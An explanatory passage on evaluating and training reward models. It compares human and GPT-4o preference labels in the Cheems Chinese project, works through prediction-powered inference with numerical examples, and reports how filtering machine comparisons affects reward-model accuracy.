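A test of reward models is less informative when a language model provides the choices instead of people, though this may cost less. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) built a test from human comparisons for *Cheems*, a project on reward models for Chinese, and made a second version with labels from GPT-4o. They then used 26 reward models to choose among 32 responses and measured, among other things, how often people preferred the chosen responses to a fixed baseline. The human-labelled test predicted these results considerably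 better than the GPT-4o version.

### Stretching the human sample

Beyond agreement, the developer often wants to know how frequently people would prefer a new policy's responses to an old one's. The reward model can label thousands of pairs at almost no cost, but its labels may be biased. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines these labels with people's choices, which are scarce but unbiased.

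Let $Y$ be 1 when a person prefers the new policy's response and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the reward model's verdict on the same pair. The developer has $n$ pairs with both and $N$ further pairs with the reward model's verdict only. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j-f(X_j)\big)$$

where $\tilde X_i$ are the pairs without human choices and $X_j$ those with them. The first sum is the reward model's opinion over the large set, and the second is its average error on the small one.

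For example, suppose the reward model scores the new policy's response higher in 62% of 10,000 pairs. In 300 other pairs that people have also judged, the reward model scores it higher in 60%, while people prefer it in 54%. The reward model therefore overstates the new policy's win rate by 6 points, and subtracting these from 62% gives an estimate of 56%. The human-labelled pairs must be a random sample from the same population as the other pairs, or the correction will be wrong. If they are, the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the reward model is.

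A bad reward model does, however, make the result less precise. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y-f)}{n}$$

If the reward model agrees with people on 70% of the 300 pairs, the margin of error is 6.2 points, compared with 5.6 from the human choices alone. Adding the 10,000 verdicts widens the margin because the reward model's errors vary more than the votes do. With yes/no verdicts and fairly even votes, the plain method helps only if agreement is above about 75%.

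The remedy is to give the reward model less weight. One multiplies $f$ by a number $\lambda$ in both sums and chooses it to minimise the variance, which for a large $N$ means

$$\lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,f)}{\operatorname{Var}(f)}$$

In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.4, which makes the estimate 54.8% and reduces the margin to 5.2 points. This gain is small, roughly the same as from collecting 55 more human choices. If the reward model agreed with people 90% of the time on evenly split votes, the same 300 choices would be as informative as about 830. The method is therefore useful when the reward model already predicts preference well, and a developer with a doubtful one would do better to collect more choices.

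Human labels can also improve the training data. For their Chinese dataset, CheemsPreference, Wen and colleagues had people compare responses to 3,260 prompts, which gave about 38,000 comparisons. GPT-4o compared every pair of responses to a larger set of about 28,000 prompts. Its judgments were sometimes inconsistent, so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on the human comparisons and used it to filter GPT-4o's. If this model scored A at 0.4, B at 0.1 and C at −0.2, the filter would drop the judgment that C beat A and leave a consistent ranking. Wen and colleagues also balanced the data so that the longer response did not win too often. The dataset includes about 332,000 of GPT-4o's comparisons.

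They then trained reward models with 72 billion parameters on different parts of the data. The table shows how often each model picked the response people preferred on prompts from real Chinese users, and its accuracy on the English RewardBench.

| Training data | Chinese user prompts (%) | RewardBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o comparisons, unfiltered | 74.3 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o comparisons, filtered by the human-trained model | 82.1 | 90.9 |
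| Filtered and balanced for length | 82.6 | 91.7 |
| Human comparisons only | 82.3 | 89.7 |
| Human comparisons and the filtered, balanced GPT-4o comparisons | 83.2 | 91.9 |

Filtering the machine comparisons raised accuracy on the Chinese prompts by almost eight points. But the human comparisons alone did as well as the filtered machine ones with about a ninth as many pairs, and combining the two added less than a point. This is expected, since the filter passes on what the human-trained model has already learned. The machine comparisons helped mainly on RewardBench, probably because they cover many more prompts. The human comparisons have an advantage on the Chinese test because the same annotation procedure produced them and the test.

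A developer could replace GPT-4o with a grader and drop benchmark pairs that a human-trained reward model would order the other way. Some of these disputed pairs would be grading errors, but in others the wrong answer would be more attractive than the right one, and those are among the most useful pairs a benchmark can supply. Sending the disputed pairs to an expert would be safer than deleting them. Filtering also cannot label pairs in which both responses pass. Since the grader already labels pairs with one correct and one incorrect response at no extra cost, most of a small budget for human comparisons should go to pairs in which both responses are correct.
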